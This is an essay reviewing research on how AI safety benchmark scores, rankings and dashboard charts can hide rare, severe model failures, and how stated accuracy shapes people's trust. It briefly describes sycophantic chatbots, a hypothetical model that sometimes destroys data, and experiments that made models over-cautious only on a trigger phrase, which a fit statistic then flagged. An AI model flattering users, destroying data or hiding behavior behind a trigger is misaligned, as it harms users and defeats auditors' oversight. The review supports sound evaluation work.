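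Items chosen this way would probably reveal few rare failures. If a is 2, an item that a model passes half the time has an information value of 1. An item that it passes 99.9% of the time, which is the kind an auditor needs to find a one-in-a-thousand failure, has a value of 0.004, so the program is unlikely to choose it.

Short tests make rare failures harder to find in two other ways. The researchers removed items on which every model got the same result, because such items cannot distinguish between models. Any removed item that every model failed would have shown a weakness they all share. Short tests also contain few items. If a model fails severely on 5 of the 1,000 items in a benchmark, a random set of 25 has only about a 12% chance of including any of those five.

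Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well short tests recovered scores and rankings, but not whether they preserved particular failures. Still, their data show that a good ability estimate can leave out many differences between models. In 41 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not distinguish one model from the other on any benchmark, yet the models in a typical pair had different results on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items.

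Their method can also help auditors find odd behavior behind an ordinary score. A statistic called person-fit flags models whose passes and failures are unlikely for their estimated ability, for example, models that fail easy items but pass hard ones. The researchers told some models to be extra cautious, but only in their weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The statistic flagged 90% of the runs with the category rule and 97% of those with the phrase, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% when the models were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of a stricter model.

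### When the total reverses the parts

An overall score can favor one model even when the other does better on every type of task. For example, if models E and F each attempt 1,000 tasks but E gets mostly risky ones, E can score worse overall even if it does better than F on both the risky tasks and the rest.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks passed | 198 of 200 (99%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
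| Risky tasks passed | 640 of 800 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| All tasks passed | 838 of 1,000 (83.8%) | 924 of 1,000 (92.4%) |

Model E is better at both kinds of task but has the worse total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It cannot happen if both models attempt the same tasks the same number of times, so a fixed benchmark normally prevents it. It can still occur when some results are missing, or when the figures come from real use and different customers bring different work.

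Missing results distort a comparison in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, which requests to refuse, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its main hypotheses and methods were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before data collection. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analyzed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model.

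Gemini's overall safety rate of 89.6% covers only three benchmarks, while the 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 covers those three and sycophancy, the hardest of the four. Opus resisted sycophancy only 49.0% of the time. Without that benchmark, its overall rate would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

The study's main purpose was to measure the effect of scaffolds, which are programs that organize how a model works through a task. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In one, called map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

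The map-reduce scaffold raised average resistance to sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But Opus's resistance rate fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while the rate for Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. An auditor who saw only the average might decide that the scaffold did not need testing, although it made Opus much more sycophantic on this benchmark. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, reported average gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the three scaffolds, which would have looked mildly reassuring.

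These changes may partly reflect the format of the benchmark's questions. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question up. In a separate comparison of matched sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% to Opus's 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but 60.0% to Opus's 75.0% when both wrote their own answers. The scoring method also differed, so neither ranking is clearly correct.

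Gringras also estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks would distinguish the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The earlier account put the estimate at zero and called reporting the benchmarks separately a mathematical necessity. The revised interval is too wide to support that claim. Its width is a good reason not to base a release decision on this composite, but it does not show that composites in general are unreliable.

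### What ranks leave out

Averaging ranks can hide a large drop in one score because ranks omit the distances between scores. D ranks first on two properties and second on one, so its average rank is 1.33, compared with 1.67 for C. If D's score for avoiding unauthorized actions fell from 90 to 40, its mean score would drop from 94.7 to 78, but its average rank would stay at 1.33, still better than C's.

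A model's rank can also change when its behavior hardly does. In the scaffold study, Llama 4 had the lowest overall safety rate of the six models when they answered directly, at 67.0%. With map-reduce it rose to third, at 67.9%, because three models that had been ahead of it got worse.

Ranks can change even when every model's answers stay the same. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five safety suites on 26 small open models. In four of the suites, a harmful response scored 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. The responses labeled ambiguous were often incoherent or had little to do with the request.

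Scoring ambiguous responses as 0.5 can make very different models look alike. Suppose half of one model's responses are safe and half are ambiguous, while another's are 75% safe and 25% harmful. Both score 0.75. The first model would rank lower, at 0.5, if ambiguous responses counted as harmful, and higher, at 1, if they counted as safe.

Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses scored as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and also with those responses excluded. They checked 16 of the models with two AI judges. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o labeled 55% of responses ambiguous, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.44 places. With a Llama model as judge, the gap averaged 4.50 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and obviously unsafe requests, GPT-4o labeled only 6% of responses ambiguous, and the gap averaged 0.75 places.

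A high score on these suites may therefore mean only that a model writes too badly to give usable harmful advice. The problem is probably smaller for large models, which had far fewer ambiguous responses on one of the suites. Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous. That penalizes incoherent models, but it creates another tie, at 0, between a model whose responses are all ambiguous and one whose responses are all harmful.

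### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

In a plain average, a category of request that users almost never make can count as much as one they make every day. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They propose relating such rates to real use by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real conversations.

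The method uses refusal rates from a benchmark and category shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The table shows the results for two models from 2024. The first four rows show how often each model failed to refuse a harmful request.

| Category | Share of real conversations | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
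| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Plain average of failure rates | | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Expected failures per 100,000 conversations | | 2,000 | 1,370 |

Claude 3 Opus has the better plain average, but Llama 3 would be expected to fail less often in real use because it refuses more requests for sexual content, by far the most common category. Yu and colleagues' claim that their method preserves model rankings is true within a category, where the method multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but adding the categories together can reverse the order.

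Weighting by prevalence helps estimate how often users will see a failure, but on its own it is a poor way to compare the risk of rare and severe harm. Llama 3 failed on self-harm more than four times as often as Opus, but this adds only about four failures per 100,000 conversations to its total. Opus's weaker performance on sexual content adds about 680 per 100,000 to Opus's total. The total barely reflects self-harm unless the calculation also weights failures by severity.

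The figures are also rough. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, WildChat's users may differ from those of other services. Benchmark requests may also be harder to handle safely than ordinary requests in the same category.

### Whether people follow the ranking

A misleading ranking matters more if people choose whatever is at the top. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) provides experimental evidence on the effect of position alone. In one condition, people and AI agents chose from randomly ordered lists, so an item's position was unrelated to its quality. If position had no effect, each place on the list would have received about the same share of choices. Position affected people's choices more than it affected the AI agents' choices.

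The result suggests that a model that ranks first by a fraction of a point could attract more users than the difference in quality justifies. However, the experiment tested herding, the tendency to copy other people's choices, rather than how people choose an AI provider. It can also be sensible to start at the top of a leaderboard, since the order carries some information.

Interviews with specialists are less worrying. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Most distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The study had few participants and relied on their own accounts of their habits, so it cannot show how much rankings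 influenced them, either directly or through colleagues whose advice they took.

Some publishers warn readers not to take rankings too literally. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service where people compare chatbots, calls the positions on the service's leaderboard "indicative rather than definitive". Another approach is to let readers build their own ranking. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), participants chose the categories that mattered to them and saw the models reordered. One participant who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro beat it on those categories. Others opened individual examples to see why a model had won.

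## How the design of a chart changes what readers notice

The second premise of the case against dashboards is that readers do not notice when a summary omits something, and so do not ask about it. If they did, the omission would do less damage. Experiments on charts are a good first test of this premise because researchers can draw the same data in two ways, show each version to a different group, and compare what the groups conclude. Nearly all of these experiments used data unrelated to AI, and most tested members of the public, so applying the results to auditors reading safety dashboards requires some justification.

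### Picking out the flawed chart

Analysts often plot a new dataset to check it for errors. Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well this works in *Looks Good To Me*, using an experiment modeled on a police line-up. Participants looked at 20 small charts at a time, each showing 50 data points. Nineteen charts showed random samples from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and one had a flaw that the participant had to find. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

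The researchers used three flaws: a spike, where several points had exactly the same value; a gap, where a stretch of points near the middle was missing; and outliers, a clump of extreme values at one end. They drew the data as histograms, which count the points in each range of values; density plots, which smooth the data into a curve; and dot plots, which show each point as a see-through dot, so that overlapping dots look darker. Each flaw came in three sizes (10, 15 or 20 points) and each chart type in three settings, such as different numbers of bars in the histogram, which made 81 line-ups per person. The team recruited 32 people online and dropped two who failed every practice line-up.

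Participants found the flawed chart 48.6% of the time, and individual scores ranged from 11% to 85%. They found 58.8% of spikes, 48.6% of outliers and 38.6% of gaps. Overall, they did best with density plots (56.8%), followed by dot plots (48.3%) and histograms (40.9%).

The settings could matter even more than the type of chart. A common default rule gives a histogram of 50 points seven bars, and participants shown that many found gaps only 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 14 bars, they found gaps 36% of the time. For one dataset with ten identical values, 35% of participants picked the flawed chart out of 20 when the charts were heavily smoothed curves, but 85% did when the charts used faint dots. Smoothing blended the ten values into their neighbors, while the ten faint dots overlapped to form a dark dot.

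No chart setting made every flaw easy to see. Heavy smoothing hid spikes but made outliers easier to find, because it widened the clump at the end of the curve. A designer therefore has to know which flaw readers will need to see, but some of the failures that most worry auditors are ones nobody predicted.

The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to safety charts. Correll and colleagues told participants which flaw to look for and that exactly one chart had it, which is more than an auditor would know. The flaws in the experiment were also far larger, at 20% to 40% of the sample, while model B's five severe failures make up 0.05% of its runs. On the other hand, an auditor understands the data better than these participants did and has more time than the 11 seconds they took on average. The finding that default settings can hide a flaw in a normal-looking chart should still apply.

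### Real changes that leave the picture the same

Correll and colleagues use the term *confuser*, from an earlier theory by two members of the team, for a change in the data that does not alter the picture. To look for one, a designer imagines a meaningful change in the data, redraws the chart and compares the two versions. Strictly, the term covers only identical pictures, but nearly identical ones cause the same problem. The researchers wrote a program that added ten identical values to a sample of 50 points, then searched ordinary chart settings for those under which the picture changed least. It found settings that almost entirely hid the added points in all three types of chart.

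A bar chart of pass rates does not show how severe Model B's failures were. The chart would be identical if B had misnamed five more files instead of destroying data five times. Even a perfect reader would need to ask for other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

Adding severity to the chart may not make severe failures visible. Suppose a designer draws each model's 10,000 runs as a bar 500 pixels tall, with separate colors for passes, trivial failures and severe failures. B's hundred failures take up five pixels, and the five severe ones take up a quarter of a pixel, which is too small to see. In a bar of the same height that covered only B's failures, the severe ones would take up 25 pixels.

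*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) describes a broader problem than confusers, which depend only on the data and the chart. A visualization mirage also depends on the reader. It is a chart that seems to support a message at first glance, although a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would cast serious doubt on that message. In the paper's first example, a bar chart shows higher sales for Y than for X, and four different datasets produce the same bars. In one dataset, a single outlier causes the whole difference. In another, the cause is a repeated value that may be an error. A third has too few sales to support any firm conclusion.

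Whether a chart misleads can depend on what the reader wants to know. Model B's bar at 99% misleads an auditor who wants the model less likely to destroy data, but not one who only wants the model that fails less often.

Missing data can also produce a mirage. When McNutt and colleagues plotted the world's total energy use by year, it appeared to fall sharply in 2012 because many countries had no figure for that year. When they plotted the average per country instead, energy use appeared to jump, because the countries with figures were members of the OECD, mostly rich countries that use more energy than the rest. Neither line showed that records were missing. A dashboard that tracks a model from month to month could mislead in the same way if results from the hardest tests arrived late.

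The choice of axis matters too. If the axis starts at 0, A's 98% and B's 99% look almost equal. If it starts at 97%, B's bar is twice as tall as A's. In a chart of failure rates, A's bar is twice as tall as B's. All three charts are accurate, but they could give an auditor quite different ideas of how much the choice of model matters.

### Error bars around an average

Good scientific charts usually show some uncertainty, and an auditor might hope that error bars would draw attention to what an average leaves out. That depends on what the bars measure. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much individual outcomes vary. The standard error measures how precisely researchers know the average, and for n observations it is

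standard error = σ / √n

Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, while a 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations. With 1,000 observations, the prediction interval is almost 32 times as wide as the confidence interval.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether people notice the difference between confidence intervals and prediction intervals in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder farther across ice than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 meters, so the special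 boulder would win only 57% of the time. One group saw the averages with confidence intervals, which extended about a meter each way. The other group saw them with prediction intervals, which extended 30 meters each way.

The researchers analyzed answers from 1,743 people, after removing those who did not realize that two standard boulders would each win half the time. These are the average answers when the caption described the same kind of interval as the chart:

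| | Estimated chance of winning | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Saw confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| Saw prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

For a player who cares only about the average payoff, the correct price is the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, divides the gap between their averages by the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here d was 1.29 for the chance of winning and 0.57 for the price.

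Other participants got a caption that described both kinds of interval. For them, the gap between the charts narrowed to a d of 0.40 for the chance of winning and 0.36 for the price. This is evidence on the second premise, because the caption contained the missing information and readers only partly used it. A footnote on a dashboard would probably help for the same reason, but it probably wouldn't fully correct the impression the chart gives.

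In a second experiment with 1,830 people, Hofman and colleagues also tested a special boulder that won 76% of the time. People who saw confidence intervals gave it only three points more than others had given the weaker boulder, while people who saw prediction intervals gave it ten points more. Participants then placed 100 balls in bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. People who had seen confidence intervals, which don't show the spread of outcomes, underestimated that spread. The standard deviation of their guesses averaged about 11 meters, against a true value of 15.3. For people who had seen prediction intervals, it averaged 17.5.

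These participants were members of the public. Auditors may understand confidence intervals, but expertise does not seem to remove the problem. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reported three preregistered experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty also overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty about the average.

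Readers should therefore make the same mistake with safety charts that put confidence intervals around a score, although no experiment in this group used such a chart. B's 99% pass rate has an interval of about ±0.2 percentage points. An auditor who mistook that narrow interval for the range of B's behavior would think B acts almost the same way every time.

The remedy of showing prediction intervals is much less likely to carry over to model dashboards. It works for boulders because slides vary widely on both sides of the average. The earlier severity scores, which run from 1 for a pass down to 0 for destroyed data, give a prediction interval of 0.995 ± 0.069 for A and 0.997 ± 0.065 for B. B's interval is narrower even though only B destroyed data, and its lower end is about 0.93, far above the 0 that B's five worst runs scored. An interval covering the middle 95% of actual runs would help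 even less. It would run from 1 to 1 for both models, because both pass more than 97.5% of the time.

Hofman and colleagues also tried an animation that showed 2.5 random slides of each boulder per second, and it worked about as well as prediction intervals. If a dashboard played B's runs at that speed, a viewer would wait more than 13 minutes on average to see one that destroyed data. The animation in the experiment lasted 6.3 minutes, and a viewer who watched B's runs for that long would have less than a 40% chance of seeing one.

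Dashboards also tend to put the average in large type, which might draw attention away from any uncertainty shown next to it. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty chart with and without a marked average, and found that marking the average biased people's estimates and decisions only slightly.

Finer comparisons between chart designs are less reliable. Hofman and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between animations and prediction intervals, but they note that an earlier study had found animations more accurate. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review, describes such conflicts as common in the field and attributes them mainly to experiments whose methods do not match their stated goals. The gap between confidence and prediction intervals is more reliable,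 since it was large and appeared in both of Hofman and colleagues' experiments.

### From a group's average to its character

Readers who underestimate variation may also draw wrong conclusions about causes. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, tested this with charts that compared groups of people on outcomes such as wages, literacy and life expectancy. Participants rated explanations of the differences from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Some explanations were personal, such as one group of waiters working harder than another, and others were external, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants. The charts contained no evidence for either kind.

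The table shows how much more people agreed with personal explanations when the chart showed less of the variation within each group.

| People analyzed | Chart showing less variation | Chart showing more variation | Extra agreement | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | Bar chart | One dot per person | 7.1 points | 0.32 |
| 434 | One dot per group average | Prediction interval | 7.3 points | 0.33 |
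| 281 | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | 5.1 points | 0.23 |

A fourth experiment, with 266 people, found that it made no difference whether the groups in the chart were of equal size.

These effects are small, and some are uncertain. In the second experiment, agreement was 5.1 points lower in a third group, which saw one dot per person, than in the group that saw plain averages, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). The third experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found for interval type. Charts that showed less variation did not significantly increase agreement with external explanations in any of the experiments, but the third gave no real evidence that the two kinds of explanation responded differently.

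An auditor could similarly infer from "B fails less often" that "B is a careful model", and then expect B to be careful in situations the test did not cover. Holder and Xiong's results make this plausible but support it only weakly, because stereotypes about groups of people may have contributed to their findings, and readers may explain the behavior of software differently.

The closest evidence about AI comes from *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which distinguishes how predictable a system feels from how well a person can predict it. Seemingly minor choices in how the researchers drew a system's explanations affected how people perceived those explanations. The experiment could not show whether the increase in perceived predictability was helpful or misleading, so it leaves open whether a better-looking chart would make an auditor too confident.

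Readers could make a more basic mistake on dashboards that show average severity. Holder and Xiong cite research in which about one person in five took the tip of a bar to be the outer limit of the data instead of the average. B's hundred failures have an average severity of about 0.29, so someone who made this mistake would conclude that none was worse than 0.29, when five scored 1, the maximum.

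### The gorilla in the data

In all of these experiments, researchers gave readers a chart. An auditor with a specific question might never plot the data at all. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, studied this with an invented dataset of 1,786 people's body mass index and step count for one day. Plotting one measure against the other produced a picture of a gorilla waving.

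The researchers gave the data to two groups of students. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data. Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without.

Yanai and Lercher describe students without a hypothesis as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.8, where the odds for each group are the number of students who found the gorilla divided by the number who missed it. Of the students without a hypothesis, 64% found it, compared with 26% of those with one, which makes them about two and a half times as likely to find it.

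With only 33 students, the result is fragile. The reported p-value was 0.034, but if one more student without hypotheses had missed the gorilla, the same test would have given 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. An approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to about 22, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The comparison also excludes students who never attempted the exercise or gave up early. Students with hypotheses were more likely to be excluded for these reasons, though not significantly so. If the excluded students differed from the rest, leaving them out could have shifted the result in either direction.

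In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the data. They found the data about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as they would be if it had no effect. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 86% confident that the effect is real. When they allowed for an effect in either direction, the ratio fell to three. They considered the idea plausible but the evidence for it modest.

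Other critics, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), objected to the experiment's design in *The data-hypothesis relationship*. They argued that a gorilla is irrelevant to a question about health, much as a gorilla-shaped cloud is irrelevant to a meteorologist. They compared the experiment to a magic trick in which the researchers hide something, distract people and then reveal what they missed. They also argued that nobody can look at data without some expectation of what they might contain, and that people asked to look for something unusual would presumably find the gorilla.

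In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, a reply published the same year, Yanai and Lercher said their whole aim was to learn whether a hypothesis would distract people. They used the gorilla only to record whether students had plotted the data, which Yanai and Lercher consider the first step in exploring it. They agreed that everyone brings background knowledge to a dataset, but said this is different from setting out to test a particular idea.

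The reply answers the objection about distraction, but it also narrows the finding. The experiment measured whether students took one simple step that their assigned questions did not require, so it provides little evidence about scientific discovery in general. The narrower finding is the relevant one for auditors, because an auditor asked to check whether a pass rate is above 98% can do so without opening a single case, and may not open one even when invited to look for anything else. The study is too small to show how often this would happen.

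Felin and colleagues' last point may matter more in practice. They did not test it, but an auditor who knew to look for destroyed data would probably find B's five cases more easily than one checking a pass rate.

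## How a stated score changes trust in a model

An auditor who reads a chart correctly still has to decide how far to trust the model behind it. Researchers have studied a simple version of this decision by telling people how accurate an AI system is and seeing whether they follow its advice. The figure people are told is the system's stated accuracy, while its observed accuracy is what they see for themselves. If readers make up for what a summary leaves out, the stated figure should lose its influence when they get better evidence or when it has little to do with the question they face.

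### Trust in words and trust in action

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Researchers measure the attitude with a questionnaire. To measure reliance, they usually have people answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and let them revise their own. Two figures come out of this:

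- **Agreement fraction** is the share of all final answers that match the AI's.
- **Switch fraction** covers only the questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed. It is the share of these on which the person changed to the AI's answer.

Suppose someone answers 20 questions, disagrees with the AI on eight, and switches to the AI's answer on two of those. The agreement fraction is 14 out of 20, or 70%, but the switch fraction is only two out of eight, or 25%. Agreement can be high without any trust, because the person and the AI often reach the same answer separately.

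The trust people report can differ from what they do. Most of the computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed distrusted the leaderboards they used. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people tried an interface that linked an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. They reported less trust in the AI than with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

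The gap may exist because people act only when their confidence passes a threshold. A person may switch only when the AI seems more likely than not to be right, so their confidence in it can rise from 55% to 75% without changing what they do. Release decisions work the same way. A better score might make an auditor more confident without changing the verdict, or it might be just enough to change it.

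### What happens when people see the model at work

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with online workers. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed dating event, then predicted whether one would want to see the other again. After seeing a model's prediction, they could revise their own. The data came from real events, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

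In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 predictions. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were given no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions from the model, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference in trust between the groups. After 20 predictions, a feedback screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

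The table shows how much of the variation between people the stated figure explained.

| Measure of trust | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Before the feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated score was 90% or 95%. Scores of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no score, so readers did not treat a mediocre score as a warning. People followed the model about as often at 90% as at 95%, so the one-point gap between models A and B would probably change an auditor's trust very little, and both would probably look trustworthy. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

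Seeing the model score 80% raised people's agreement with it in every group, even among those who had expected 95%. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's accuracy with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched it in the first half. An auditor reading a dashboard usually hasn't attempted the model's tasks, so can't make that comparison.

The second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether a very good or very bad record would override the stated figure. After participants saw the model score 55%, whether they had first read 60% or 90% no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. After they saw it score 100%, the higher figure still increased their trust. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures that were further apart, 50% and 90%, and these affected trust even when the model had scored only 55%. Observed accuracy affected trust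 whichever figure people had read.

These reactions were fairly sensible. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. It will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times, so a score of 55% is good reason to doubt that the figure applies.

But this kind of correction works only when errors are common. An auditor who watches 20 randomly chosen runs of model B has about a 1% chance of seeing it destroy data.

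People also need some way to find out that an answer was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with language models, without stating their accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions on science, facts, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

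When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell from several minutes of conversation which assistant to believe. However, the researchers had deliberately picked questions that people find hard. In an earlier check, students choosing between two options got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor who can verify what a model did, for example by checking whether a file still exists, is better able to judge whether to believe it.

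### Adding the model's own confidence

Many models can attach a confidence score to each answer, which could help readers see where an overall figure doesn't apply. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed dating task with 1,224 people and varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy (55% or 95%), and its confidence scores (low, from 0.5 to 0.8, or high, from 0.8 to 1). After each prediction, participants also estimated the chance that the model was right.

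The table gives the effects after the feedback screen, measured in Cohen's d. A dash means the researchers found no effect.

| Change | Estimated chance that the model is right | Agreement | Switching | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

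The 0.10 estimate for reported trust could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21. The higher stated figure increased switching and reported trust mainly among people who had seen the model do well.

High confidence scores made people say the model was more likely to be right, but did not make them follow it more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have anchored on the score, because they saw a number between 0 and 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale. If a study showed auditors a 99% pass rate and then asked them to rate the model's safety out of 100, their answers might also partly repeat the number they had just seen.

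The confidence result also suggests that readers may not use case-by-case information even when they have it. Participants mostly ignored it once they had an overall record, although that record covered only 20 predictions. They may have had a good reason, since a model's confidence scores can be wrong too.

### Making a percentage easier to understand

Perhaps stated accuracy has small effects because people don't have a good sense of what percentages mean. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy…*, tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. One group saw only an AI's advice, and a second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read the advice, the accuracy figure and a comparison saying the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against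 covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the percentage nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. People who knew the subject of the comparison well found it more useful and reported understanding the system better. But the group shown comparisons made correct decisions 48% of the time, compared with 54% for the group shown only the AI's advice and 55% for the group shown the percentage. In a follow-up study, 248 people saw all three comparisons, and their reliance on the AI did not depend on which one they were reading.

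The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so participants would have scored 70% by always following it. They averaged 52%. According to He and colleagues, people may have overestimated their own skill, and the comparisons may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong. The study did not measure overconfidence directly, so this explanation is a guess.

The result is compatible with the speed dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% did not increase trust either. According to He and colleagues, people in the first of those experiments agreed with the model on about 75% of final answers when they saw no figure, and on about 80% when they saw a figure of 90% or 95%. The increase is modest, but scores on safety dashboards are often in this higher range.

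### Labels, certificates and audits

Some summaries are words or seals instead of numbers. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing part of a €100,000 inheritance. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an automated adviser, which came with no assurance for one group, a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection body known for testing cars) for another, and a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' preferences for the third.

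| Assurance | Reported trust (1 to 5) | Sense of knowing how it works (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,700 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,500 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,000 |

Only the middle column shows a statistically significant difference. People with the proof felt they understood the adviser better but did not report trusting it more. The effect on investment is uncertain. The €4,300 gap between people with the proof and those with no assurance has a 95% interval of about −€3,200 to €11,900, so a fairly large effect is still possible.

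The wording may also have weakened the certificate's effect. Participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. A company advertising a certificate would probably make that warning less prominent. Participants later read that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This changed their trust much more than the certificate had, although they also read that the result was partly due to the market.

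*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no such effect. Readers may also misunderstand what a label covers. Tausch and colleagues describe early research on online shopping in which customers took a seal for secure business practices as a sign of good products. Similarly, a company could read a certificate for a developer's testing procedures as evidence that the model had passed every important test.

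Warnings, by contrast, aim to reduce misplaced trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot took their side, and some people saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18) and performance (d = −0.11), but did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

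The researchers conclude that the labels changed perceptions but not influence. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the 95% interval for the effect on people's belief that they were in the right includes a reduction of up to 0.19, as large as the drop in moral trust. Still, any protection from the banner was small at best. A dashboard warning that "scores may not reflect severe failures" might likewise make readers more skeptical of the score without changing their verdict.

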